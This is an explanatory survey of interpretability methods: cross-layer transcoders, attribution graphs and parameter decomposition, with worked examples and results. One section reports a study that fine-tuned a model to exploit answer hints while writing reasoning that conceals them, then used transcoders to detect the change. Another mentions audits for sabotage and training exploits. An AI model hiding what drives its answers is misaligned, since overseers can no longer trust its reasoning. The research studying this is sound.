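Suppose the first MLP layer writes a direction $u$ with strength 1 when the token is "Copenhagen", and the next two layers amplify it by writing as much of $u$ as they read. Layer 2 then reads and writes 1, and layer 3 reads and writes 2. Per-layer transcoders need three Copenhagen features to imitate this, each activating the next, while a CLT needs only one, which reads at layer 1 and has decoder vectors $u$, $u$ and $2u$ for the three layers. Both write $4u$ in total.

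Ameisen and colleagues found chains like this in practice. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of length seven made entirely of Copenhagen features, while the CLT's Copenhagen features were all in layer 1. For this kind of analogy, the average path from the prompt to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. Long chains are also fragile, because one missing feature can make it impossible to trace the circuit further back.

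The shorter description omits layer 3's dependence on layer 2. If we removed what layer 2 writes, the real layer 3 would read 1 and write 1, but the CLT feature would still write $2u$ there. A CLT can therefore skip steps that the model takes, as *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates in a toy model.

Let $x^{\ell}$ be the residual stream that the MLP at layer $\ell$ reads, and $y^{\ell}$ that MLP's output. The CLT computes

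$$z^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\,m} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{m} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell\to m}\, z^{\ell}$$

Every layer has one encoder, but it has a separate decoder for each layer it writes to. All layers train together, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m}\lVert \hat{y}^{\,m}-y^{m}\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\,\lVert d_i^{\ell}\rVert\, z_i^{\ell}\big)$$

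where $d_i^{\ell}$ is all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ joined end to end, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The tanh function rises almost in a straight line from zero and then levels off at 1. A feature for which the quantity in brackets is 3 already costs $0.995\lambda$, so doubling its activation adds almost nothing. The penalty thus discourages the CLT from using many features at once, but it weakens strongly active features much less than the original transcoder penalty does.

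Anthropic's largest CLTs had 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% on the research model, with 88 features active per token, and 21.7% on Haiku, with 235 active.

Part of the CLT's advantage over per-layer transcoders could come from its size, because it has many more parameters for the same number of features. Researchers from five organisations compared the two designs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B in a joint report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. CLTs generally did better even with equal numbers of parameters, but per-layer transcoders weren't dramatically worse.

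### From a prompt to an attribution graph

The procedure first replaces every MLP output with the CLT's reconstruction, producing a replacement model that keeps the original attention layers. With the 10-million-feature CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original 18-layer model's on 50% of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues tested only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes the easiest cases. Errors also build up from layer to layer in this test.

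A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model and record, at every layer and token position, the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction:

$$\varepsilon^{m} = y^{m}-\hat{y}^{\,m}$$

They then add these differences back as constants and, like Dunefsky and colleagues, freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original on this one prompt. This would be true however bad the CLT was, so the match is no evidence for the features. How much the error terms contribute matters much more.

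With attention and normalisation frozen, the only nonlinearity left is the one that turns features on and off. The effects of features on one another's inputs are therefore linear, and we can calculate them exactly. The attribution graph has a node for each active feature, each token of the prompt, each error term and each likely next token. An edge from feature $s$ at layer $\ell_s$ to feature $t$ at layer $\ell_t$ has the weight

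$$A_{s\to t} = z_s \sum_{m=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} \big(d_s^{\,m}\big)^{\!\top} J_m\, e_t$$

Here $d_s^{\,m}$ is what $s$ writes at layer $m$, $e_t$ is the encoder vector of $t$, and $J_m$ combines all the linear routes between them, through the residual stream and through attention heads with frozen patterns. If the only route is the residual stream at a single position, $J_m$ is the identity matrix and each term is the same dot product as for per-layer transcoders. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the JumpReLU. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

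Suppose feature $s$ has activation 4 and writes at two layers before $t$, with dot products of 0.5 and 0.25. Its edge to $t$ is $4 \times (0.5 + 0.25) = 3$. If another feature contributes $-1$, and a token and an error node each contribute 0.5, the total input to $t$ is 3.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node. In the example, the four inputs to $t$ get shares of 60%, 20%, 10% and 10%. If $N$ is the matrix of these shares, then

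$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

adds up the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. The pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This typically removes nine nodes out of ten and all but one edge in 500.

Two scores computed from the same matrix measure how much of a graph is error. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces all the way back to the prompt's tokens. On one representative prompt, before pruning, the scores were as follows.

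| | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two methods leave nearly the same amount of error at each node, but longer paths accumulate more of it. If 80% of the influence remains after each step, 64% is left after two steps and 41% after four. Even in the CLT's graph, about 39% of the influence on the output starts in nodes that nobody can interpret. Pruning lowers completeness further. In a graph for an acronym prompt, completeness fell from 0.87 with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55.

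A more accurate transcoder doesn't always give a better graph. In the joint report's experiments on GPT-2, skip connections reduced the reconstruction error of per-layer transcoders without significantly improving their replacement scores. The researchers suspect that skip connections pass errors from earlier layers to later ones. When they trained a set of transcoders further to match the model's final predictions, the KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly too, from 0.723 to 0.705.

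A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, and researchers group related ones by hand into "supernodes". Grouping helps because the features are often too specific. On twelve prompts that Haiku completed with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve. On a prompt that asked for an acronym, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but they could be treated as one because only the letter D mattered. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering but found no method that covered every kind of grouping they needed.

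The last step is to test the graph in the original model. Researchers change the activations of a group of features, add the resulting change to the model's MLP outputs over a range of layers, and run the rest of the model normally. They usually multiply the activations by a negative number, which is a stronger intervention than turning the features off. Nothing else can change in response within that range, so direct effects there automatically agree with the graph. The informative effects are those on later features and the model's output.

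Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature (1 would mean identical rankings). Agreement was worse when the researchers compared the whole local replacement model with the original. One layer after a change, its effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

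### An example: the capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the procedure to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model might infer that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve its capital, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

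In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activated a group that promotes the names of capitals, which the researchers labelled "say a capital". The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both fed into "say Austin". The graph also showed a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, which seems to work alongside the two-step computation.

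The researchers fixed their labels and groups before intervening. When they inhibited the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features weakened, "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they inhibited "say a capital", the Texas features stayed active, but the model no longer answered with a capital.

The most specific test swapped the Texas features for California ones. The researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a group of California features in the position where the Texas features had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku output "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain this, because the prompt still contained "Dallas". Similar swaps with places that aren't US states sometimes needed stronger interventions.

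In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B with a public CLT of 2.5 million features. On a version of the same prompt, the model gave "Austin" a probability of 0.441. The researchers multiplied the Texas features by −4, set the California features to 10 times their usual value and applied the change over layers 16 to 21. "Sacramento" rose to 0.303 and "Austin" fell to 0.087.

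These very large changes to the activations show that the model can use a state feature to choose a capital, but they don't show how much of the original answer came through that route.

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, including the Dallas prompt. Even for these prompts, the graphs covered only a small part of what the model was doing.

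Many of the failures come from freezing the attention patterns. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that token. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the label of the correct option but left out how the model determined that 1945 was right.

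On other prompts, error nodes make the circuit hard to trace. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a scrambled-text request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were errors. Graphs also include only active features, so they can miss features whose suppression affected the output. For example, familiar names suppress Haiku's features for being unable to answer. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

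Even a successful attribution graph describes only one run of the model. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's joint report compares these graphs to execution traces. A graph can show how the model adds 57 and 39, but it can't directly show how the model adds numbers in general.

### Planning in the Qwen-3 models

Lindsey and colleagues also found evidence that Haiku plans its rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features at the line break changed the last word of the second line. The researchers found features for a planned word in about half the poems they examined.

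*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses per-layer transcoders to test for this kind of planning in five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen call something planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that fit it.

Their simplest task used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "a" or "an" before it can output "accountant". The 14B model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". In the graphs, features for "accountant" were already active on the word "is" and promoted features for outputting "an".

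Removing these features made the successful models worse at choosing "an". Where a model had failed, multiplying the features by five improved its choice considerably, including for the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying random features didn't help. Neither intervention had much effect on prompts that needed "a", perhaps because the models choose "a" by default. The effects became much weaker when the researchers stopped other features from reacting, so the "accountant" features must act partly through those other features rather than only promoting "an" directly.

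Rhymes gave a weaker result. The models completed 985 opening lines, and the 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen then intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and boosting those for a new one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, so these features influenced the rhyme in advance. But the words the models wrote before the new rhyme did not make it any more likely than the original words had.

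This negative result is less certain than the positive one for "an", because the automatic rule for finding rhyme features missed a fair number of them. The study also covers only one family of models. It shows what circuit tracing can do with many prompts and controls, whereas the Dallas example used a single prompt and its variations.

### Memory in AI agents

*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traces circuits in a system that calls a model several times. It mainly studies mem0, an open-source program that gives an AI agent memory that lasts across conversations. Mem0 uses the model for three operations: "write" extracts facts from a conversation, "manage" decides whether to add, update or delete a stored fact, and "read" answers a question from the facts retrieved.

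For each operation and model, the researchers built 200 attribution graphs with per-layer transcoders and picked the ten features that recurred most. On separate examples, they removed these ten features and measured how much the probability of the model's preferred token changed. They also measured the change from removing ten random features active at the same layers. The table gives the difference between the two changes.

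| Model | Write | Manage | Read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 0.004 | 0.259 | 0.012 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.697 | 0.417 | 0.374 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.224 | 0.172 | 0.142 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 0.351 | 0.048 | 0.146 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.33 |

In both families, the smallest model had a detectable circuit for managing memories but none for writing or reading them. Mao and colleagues conclude that small models can decide what to do with a memory before they can reliably extract or use its content. The order depends partly on the format, because the smallest Qwen model also had a detectable circuit for writing with another memory program, A-MEM.

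A model with a value near zero may still be able to do the task. The 0.6B model answered 34% of questions correctly, so the relevant computation may be in the attention layers or spread over many features. The lower values for larger models seem to have a similar cause. In the 8B model, the value for writing rose from 0.224 to 0.358 when the researchers removed 100 features instead of 10.

They also used the circuits to identify which operation caused a wrong answer. They reran only the final "read" step, removed 30 features typical of each operation in turn, and attributed the error to the operation whose features mattered most to the answer. This method identified the correct operation in 76.2% of 193 failures of the 8B model, compared with 73.1% for a language model that read the full log and 67.4% for a classifier trained on the 8B model's hidden states.

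The lead over the language model is about six cases. The correct labels also came partly from a language model, which agreed with human raters 79–84% of the time. So the result shows that circuits contain useful information about failures, but not that they are clearly better than reading the log. Accuracy was lower for the 4B model (57.1%) and the 14B model (70.4%).

Strengthening the memory's features did not reliably repair it. In the 4B model, multiplying the features by five cut fact recall from 84% to 22%, but multiplying them by ten raised it to 87%.

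### Detecting changes from fine-tuning

Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, used CLTs to look for signs of hidden behaviour. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B to exploit hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned the hint. The model was right 98% of the time with hints and 38% without. They applied the public CLTs for the original model to the fine-tuned one. Where these CLTs reconstruct the fine-tuned model's activations badly, fine-tuning has probably added new computation.

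The reconstruction got worse mainly at layers 20 to 23. Two features that were never active in the original model were active on every prompt tested. The pattern of errors was almost the same for correct and incorrect hints (correlation 0.971). Singhal and Kumar take this as proof that the model conceals hints in the same way whatever they contain.

However, the hint-specific part of the signal was about ten times smaller than the total change, and the CLTs could not distinguish reading hints from harmless changes in format. If most of the signal comes from general effects of fine-tuning, a high correlation between the two conditions is unsurprising. The method located a change in a model that the researchers knew they had altered, but an auditor could not have used it to determine whether the change was dangerous.

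### Public tools and costs

All these studies of open models depend on a few public transcoders. Hanna and colleagues listed most of them when they released circuit-tracer, a free library that builds, prunes and displays attribution graphs and runs interventions. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 added transcoders for the Gemma 3 family.

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
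| Gemma 2 2B | yes | yes, in two sizes |
| Llama 3.2 1B | yes | yes |
| Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | yes | – |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | yes, with skip connections | for two of the smaller models |

Using existing transcoders takes little compute. Circuit-tracer can analyse Gemma 2 2B on a GPU with 15 GB of memory, which Google Colab provides for free, and the website Neuronpedia offers the same analysis without any programming. Hanna and Ameisen estimate that the computation for their planning study takes about one day on a single H200 GPU, though they recommend 3 TB of disk space.

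Training a CLT takes much more compute than training per-layer transcoders, mainly because a CLT has more decoders. In a 16-layer model, per-layer transcoders have 16 decoder matrices, while a CLT has $16+15+\dots+1 = 136$. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and one with 5 million features for the 9B model about 3,844 hours.

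Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released *CLT-Forge*, an open library for training CLTs, partly because Anthropic hasn't published its training code. They trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features per layer, in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs. With a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, this CLT has roughly 20 billion parameters, many times more than the model it describes.

Storage is another obstacle, because training needs the activations of every layer, which would take up about 20 TB for 300 million tokens. Draye and colleagues reduced this to around 4 TB by storing the numbers less precisely and compressing them, which introduced a 12.5% error in the stored activations. They report replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These are better than Anthropic's figures for its 18-layer model, but the models and prompts differ.

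### Use in audits of released models

Anthropic also tried attribution graphs when it assessed its commercial model Claude Opus 4.6 for alignment problems such as sabotage and the exploitation of flaws in training tasks. In the model's system card, published in February 2026, Anthropic describes this work as experimenting with interpretability methods "as practical tools", and lists SAE features alongside the graphs. This doesn't establish that the graphs revealed a problem other methods had missed, or that the assessment would have come out differently without them.

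## Parameter decomposition: splitting the weights into parts that sum to the original

A transcoder can match an MLP layer's output closely and still compute it differently, because it is a separate network with its own weights. Parameter decomposition instead writes the model's original weights as a sum of simple parts, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input. Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun, Lee Sharkey and their colleagues have developed three versions of the method since January 2025, first at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and then at the interpretability company Goodfire.

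Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a transcoder can represent computations that the layer it replaces can't perform. To choose the right substitute, researchers must already have a fairly clear idea of what the layer's computation looks like. If they guess wrong, the transcoder may fit the data with a structure that the model doesn't have.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) points out that a transcoder for a purely linear layer could keep lowering its loss by adding more and narrower features, even though the layer is only one matrix. Parameter decomposition can't keep adding parts in this way, because the parts have to sum to that matrix.

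Any combination of the parts fits the original architecture, so removing some parts leaves a network with the same neurons and nonlinearities. But there are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum, and most of them are meaningless, so whether the parts mean anything depends on the criteria used to choose them.

### What counts as a part

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat a model's weights as one long vector and define a mechanism as another vector of the same length. For example, a model might store the fact that the sky is blue using neurons scattered over several layers. They contend that a single vector of weights implements this fact. Subtracting that vector from the model's weights should leave the output unchanged on inputs where the model doesn't use the fact.

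Later versions build such vectors from subcomponents, which are rank-one pieces of a single weight matrix. A subcomponent has a direction $v$ that it reads and a direction $u$ that it writes. Given an input $x$, it computes the number $v \cdot x$ and outputs that multiple of $u$. The matrix is approximately the sum of its subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

For example, the pentagon model of Elhage, Hume and colleagues has a $2 \times 5$ compression matrix, with one column for each feature. We can write this matrix as a sum of five subcomponents, each of which keeps one column and has zeros elsewhere. When only the third feature is present, the other four subcomponents multiply zero, so we can remove them without changing the output.

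Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, would give only two pieces here because the matrix has rank two, and nearly every input would need both. Parameter decomposition allows more pieces than the rank of the matrix so that it can separate features in superposition.

### The four requirements

The parts have to sum to the original weights because many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. Parts that only reproduced the behaviour might sum to the weights of a different network.

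The model should need as few parts as possible on any one input. The weights of the individual neurons sum to the original weights exactly, but the list of neurons is long and most of them are polysemantic. Braun and colleagues follow the minimum description length principle, which holds that the best account of some data is the shortest.

This requirement assumes that the model doesn't use all of its parts all the time. A reader of Bushnaq and colleagues' LessWrong announcement objected that the circuits most worth understanding, such as those behind deception, might be active on a large share of tokens. The team replied that the method can find parts that are used on almost every token, and that it had done so in an attention layer. They conceded that it would have trouble separating many circuits in one layer if all of them were active at every position.

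The parts that an input doesn't need should be removable in any combination, partly or completely. Bushnaq and colleagues included this in their definition of an unneeded part in 2025, and their 2026 paper lists it as a separate requirement.

Finally, each part should be simple. Otherwise we could declare the whole model to be one part, which would meet the other three requirements without explaining anything.

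### Why "in any combination" matters

Suppose on some input one part raises the score of a token by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. Both parts are therefore needed under the stricter rule, though they could count as unneeded under a rule that only tests removing all the unneeded parts together.

Bushnaq and colleagues give a more damaging counterexample. For every input $x$ in the training data, we can make up a separate low-rank component $\theta_x$ that gives the right output on $x$, and label it as necessary only on $x$. We then add one last component, equal to the original weights minus the sum of the made-up ones, and label it as never necessary. The components sum to the original weights, each input needs only one, and removing all the others at once leaves the output correct. But this decomposition is a lookup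 table of the training data, and we could construct it without examining how the model computes its outputs.

We can try a small version of this on a $2 \times 2$ identity matrix, which copies its input. Suppose the input is always one of the five pentagon directions $u_1, \dots, u_5$, each of length 1. The honest decomposition has two subcomponents, and nearly every input needs both. The dishonest one has five subcomponents $u_i u_i^{\top}$, of which each input needs only one. These five sum to 2.5 times the identity, so the decomposition also includes a filler of −1.5 times the identity. On the input $u_1$:

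| Parts present | Output |
|---|---|
| All of them | $2.5u_1 - 1.5u_1 = u_1$ |
| Only the first | $u_1$ |
| The first and the filler | $u_1 - 1.5u_1 = -0.5u_1$ |
| The first and its neighbour | $u_1 + 0.31u_2$ |

The dishonest decomposition looks better than the honest one in the first two rows, but the last two rows show that its supposedly unneeded parts change the output when they are present without the others.

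The stricter rule also lets researchers combine explanations. If the parts in a set $S_1$ are enough on the input $x_1$, and those in $S_2$ are enough on $x_2$, then the parts in either set should work on both inputs:

$$f\Big(x_1 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2}\theta_i\Big) \approx f(x_1\,|\,\theta), \qquad f\Big(x_2 \,\Big|\, \sum_{i \in S_1 \cup S_2}\theta_i\Big) \approx f(x_2\,|\,\theta)$$

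In principle, one could explain how the model handles single prompts, combine those explanations into an account of a behaviour such as closing brackets, and work up towards the whole model. Components that don't reflect the model's real mechanisms would fail as soon as one tried to combine the explanations.

### The first version: attribution-based parameter decomposition

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun and colleagues introduced, learns a set of components $P_1, \dots, P_C$, each as large as the model's full set of weights. Training repeats two steps. APD first uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output on the current input. It then runs the model with only the $k$ highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output. The three losses are

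$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithful}} = \mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta, \sum_c P_c\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{minimal}} = D\Big(f(x|\theta),\, f\big(x\,\big|\!\sum_{c \in \text{top } k}\! P_c\big)\Big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{simple}} = \sum_{c \in \text{top } k}\sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p$$

Here $D$ measures the difference between two outputs, and $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ is the $m$-th singular value of component $c$ in matrix $l$. With $p$ below 1, the last term favours low-rank components (those with few nonzero singular values) that occupy few layers. In some experiments, Braun and colleagues also trained some of the hidden activations to match the original model's, since the components might otherwise learn to produce the same output through a different computation.

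APD had serious practical problems. A thousand components took up a thousand times as much memory as the model. Researchers also had to choose $k$, the typical number of active components, which they wouldn't normally know in advance, and APD found the right answer only for a narrow range of $k$. APD used gradients to select components, but gradients describe the effect of small changes and can be a very poor guide to the effect of removing a component. When the selection was wrong, APD trained the wrong components.

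### The second version: random masks and learned importance

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), from June 2025, replaces the full-size components with subcomponents. For a $768 \times 3072$ matrix, each subcomponent has 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for a full-size component.

SPD also replaces the gradient estimates with a learned causal importance $g_c(x)$ for every subcomponent, a number from 0 to 1. In the 2025 experiments, a very small network for each subcomponent predicts this number from $v_c \cdot x$. The causal importance sets a lower limit on a mask $m_c$, which multiplies the subcomponent:

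$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c, \qquad r_c \in [0,1], \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^{\top}$$

If the importance is 1, the mask must be 1 and the subcomponent stays as it is. If the importance is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1. The output must stay nearly the same for any choice of the numbers $r_c$.

For example, a matrix with three subcomponents might feed three ReLU neurons, A, B and C, with biases of 0, −1 and 0.6. On the current input, the first subcomponent adds 2 to A, the second adds 0.5 to B, and the third subtracts 2 from C. The subcomponents' importances are 1, 0 and 0.3, so their masks can lie in $[1,1]$, $[0,1]$ and $[0.3,1]$.

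| Masks | A, B, C before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (the original layer) | 2, −0.5, −1.4 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0.5, 0.65 | 2, −0.75, −0.7 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0.3 | 2, −0.5, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0.3 | 2, −1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0.1 (not allowed) | 2, −1, 0.4 | 2, 0, 0.4 |

We can't reduce the first subcomponent without changing A. Removing the second makes no difference, because B is off either way. The third keeps C off, and 30% of it is just enough to do so. An importance of 0.3 therefore means that we can remove up to 70% of the subcomponent, not that it is responsible for 30% of the output.

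Checking every allowed combination of masks is impossible, so SPD draws each $r_c$ at random between 0 and 1 and trains the masked model to match the original output. A second loss does the same but masks only one matrix at a time, which gives a less noisy training signal. Setting every importance to 1 would match the output perfectly, so SPD also penalizes the sum of $|g_c(x)|^p$. Training lowers each importance until the random masks start to damage the output, and at the same time adjusts the subcomponents so that more of them can be removed.

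SPD no longer requires choosing a number $k$, although researchers still have to set the strength of the penalty. It tests importance by removing subcomponents instead of relying on gradients. Subcomponents with zero importance are still partly present under most masks, so training can correct them if they are wrong. Because rank-one subcomponents are already fairly simple, SPD drops APD's simplicity loss, which made the components too small.

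### Tests on models with known mechanisms

Both teams tested their methods on small networks for which they had a good idea of the correct decomposition. In the superposition model, each part should match one column of the weight matrix. For every column, the researchers found the best-matching part and measured the cosine similarity between the two and the ratio of their lengths. Both measures would equal 1 in a perfect decomposition.

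| Model | Similarity: APD | Similarity: SPD | Length ratio: APD | Length ratio: SPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, with an identity matrix | failed | 1.000 | failed | 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, with an identity matrix | failed | 1.000 | failed | 1.031 |

APD found the right directions in the plain models, but its components were 7–11% too short. The method was also fragile. For the smaller model, Braun and colleagues had to calculate the attributions differently, which didn't help in other experiments.

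The last two models have an identity matrix inserted between compression and reconstruction. SPD correctly split this matrix into only as many subcomponents as it has dimensions, even though the model passes many more features through it. These subcomponents were nearly always active together.

A harder test used a network with a single MLP layer of 50 neurons, trained to compute $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 inputs. The network has to spread each function over several neurons, and each neuron contributes to several functions. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions. Braun and colleagues then removed half of the components at random. The output usually changed little if the component for the active input remained, but the error was large if that component was removed. However, some components also partly computed a second function.

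SPD found 100 subcomponents in the layer's input matrix, one per function, and these matched the original weights more closely than APD's components did. APD had split the output matrix into about 100 parts, also one per function, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that were all in use together, so they amount to one part that sends the neurons' activations back to the residual stream. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute APD's result to a poor choice of $k$. That seems plausible, but they were unsure beforehand which answer was right, so the output matrix was not a test against a known solution.

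The researchers also spread the neurons over several layers. With two layers, more of APD's components mixed two functions, and it performed poorly on deeper models. SPD worked on both two and three layers, finding subcomponents in every layer's input matrix that together computed each function. But its results on these multilayer models depended on the random starting point, and the researchers grouped the subcomponents across layers themselves, using their knowledge of which function each one served.

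These tests show that SPD can separate functions that share neurons, which neither a list of neurons nor singular value decomposition can do. But the toy models do one simple thing many times, with inputs that are rarely active together. When the team moved on to language models, they found faults in SPD's decompositions that the toy models hadn't revealed.

### The third version: worst-case masks

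*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends SPD to transformers by adding a loss that sets every mask to exactly its causal importance, with no randomness. This makes the training signal less noisy and helps the method converge. Bushnaq and colleagues leave this loss out of their 2026 method. They found that training on it makes a nearly perfect match trivial to achieve, but such a match doesn't show that the decomposition has captured more of the model's computation. The loss tests only one point in the allowed range of masks, like the second row of the identity-matrix example.

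Random masks cover the whole range, but they can miss the combinations that cause the largest errors. When a thousand subcomponents each have a random mask, their errors tend to cancel out, so the average error can be small even if some particular combination ruins the output. Bushnaq and colleagues found such combinations in decompositions they had trained with random masks alone.

Their adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) therefore adds a second optimiser, which adjusts the numbers $r_c$ to make the error as large as possible. The full loss, with the coefficients they used, is

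$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VPD}} = 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{stoch}} + 2\times10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} + 10^{-4}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} + 10^{7}\,\mathcal{L}_{\Delta}$$

The first two terms compare the masked model with the original one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stoch}} = \mathbb{E}_{r}\; D\big(f(x|W),\, f(x|W'(r))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \max_{r}\; D\big(f(x|W),\, f(x|W'(r))\big)$$

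Here $D$ is the KL divergence between their predictions, averaged over a batch of text. The random term stops training from stalling early on and from improving the worst case at the expense of the average case.

Finding the true maximum would take too long, so the second optimiser makes three adjustments per training step and carries its values over to the next. For evaluation, the researchers start a fresh search on each batch. A long enough search can still find masks that destroy the output.

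Complete robustness would also be the wrong goal. Suppose 100 circuits are inactive on some input, but each still adds noise of size 0.01 to the output, equally likely to be positive or negative. The noise typically totals about 0.1. An unrestricted search could remove the negative contributions and keep the positive ones, raising the total to about 0.5, even though none of these circuits has a real role on this input.

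When evaluating a decomposition, Bushnaq and colleagues limit this by using the same values of $r_c$ for every text in a batch. One choice of masks is unlikely to fit the noise on many different texts, so it should do widespread damage only if the decomposition has a systematic fault. Using the same masks for every text is also closer to how people would use a decomposition. Someone erasing a model's knowledge of biology, for example, would remove the same parts on every text and want texts on other subjects to be unaffected.

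**Penalties on use.** The next two terms in the loss depend on how much each subcomponent is used. Let $s_c$ be the sum of $|g_c|^p$ for subcomponent $c$ over the $N$ tokens in a batch. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imp}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{freq}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1+s_c)$$

The importance term is the same kind of penalty as in SPD. During training, its exponent $p$ falls steadily from 2 to 0.4. At the start, an importance of 0.3 has a penalty of only 0.09, compared with 1 for full importance, which makes it easy to adjust. By the end, the penalty is 0.62, which pushes the importance strongly toward zero.

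The frequency term deals with a weakness of rank-one pieces. If two unrelated mechanisms write in the same direction, their sum is still rank one:

$$u v_1^{\top} + u v_2^{\top} = u\,(v_1+v_2)^{\top}$$

A single subcomponent could then do both jobs, and the importance term does not favor separating them. Suppose each job comes up on 4 tokens in a batch, with no overlap. A combined subcomponent has $s = 8$ and two separate ones have $s = 4$ each, so the sum is 8 either way. But the frequency term, before dividing by $N$, is $8\log_2 9 \approx 25.4$ for the combined subcomponent and $2 \times 4\log_2 5 \approx 18.6$ for the separate ones.

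Bushnaq and colleagues had seen signs of this problem. Some subcomponents seemed to have two unrelated roles, depending on whether $v \cdot x$ was strongly positive or strongly negative. They chose the logarithm mostly by trial and error, and supported the choice by arguing that frequently used parts need more precise values. They acknowledge that nobody has a principled general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

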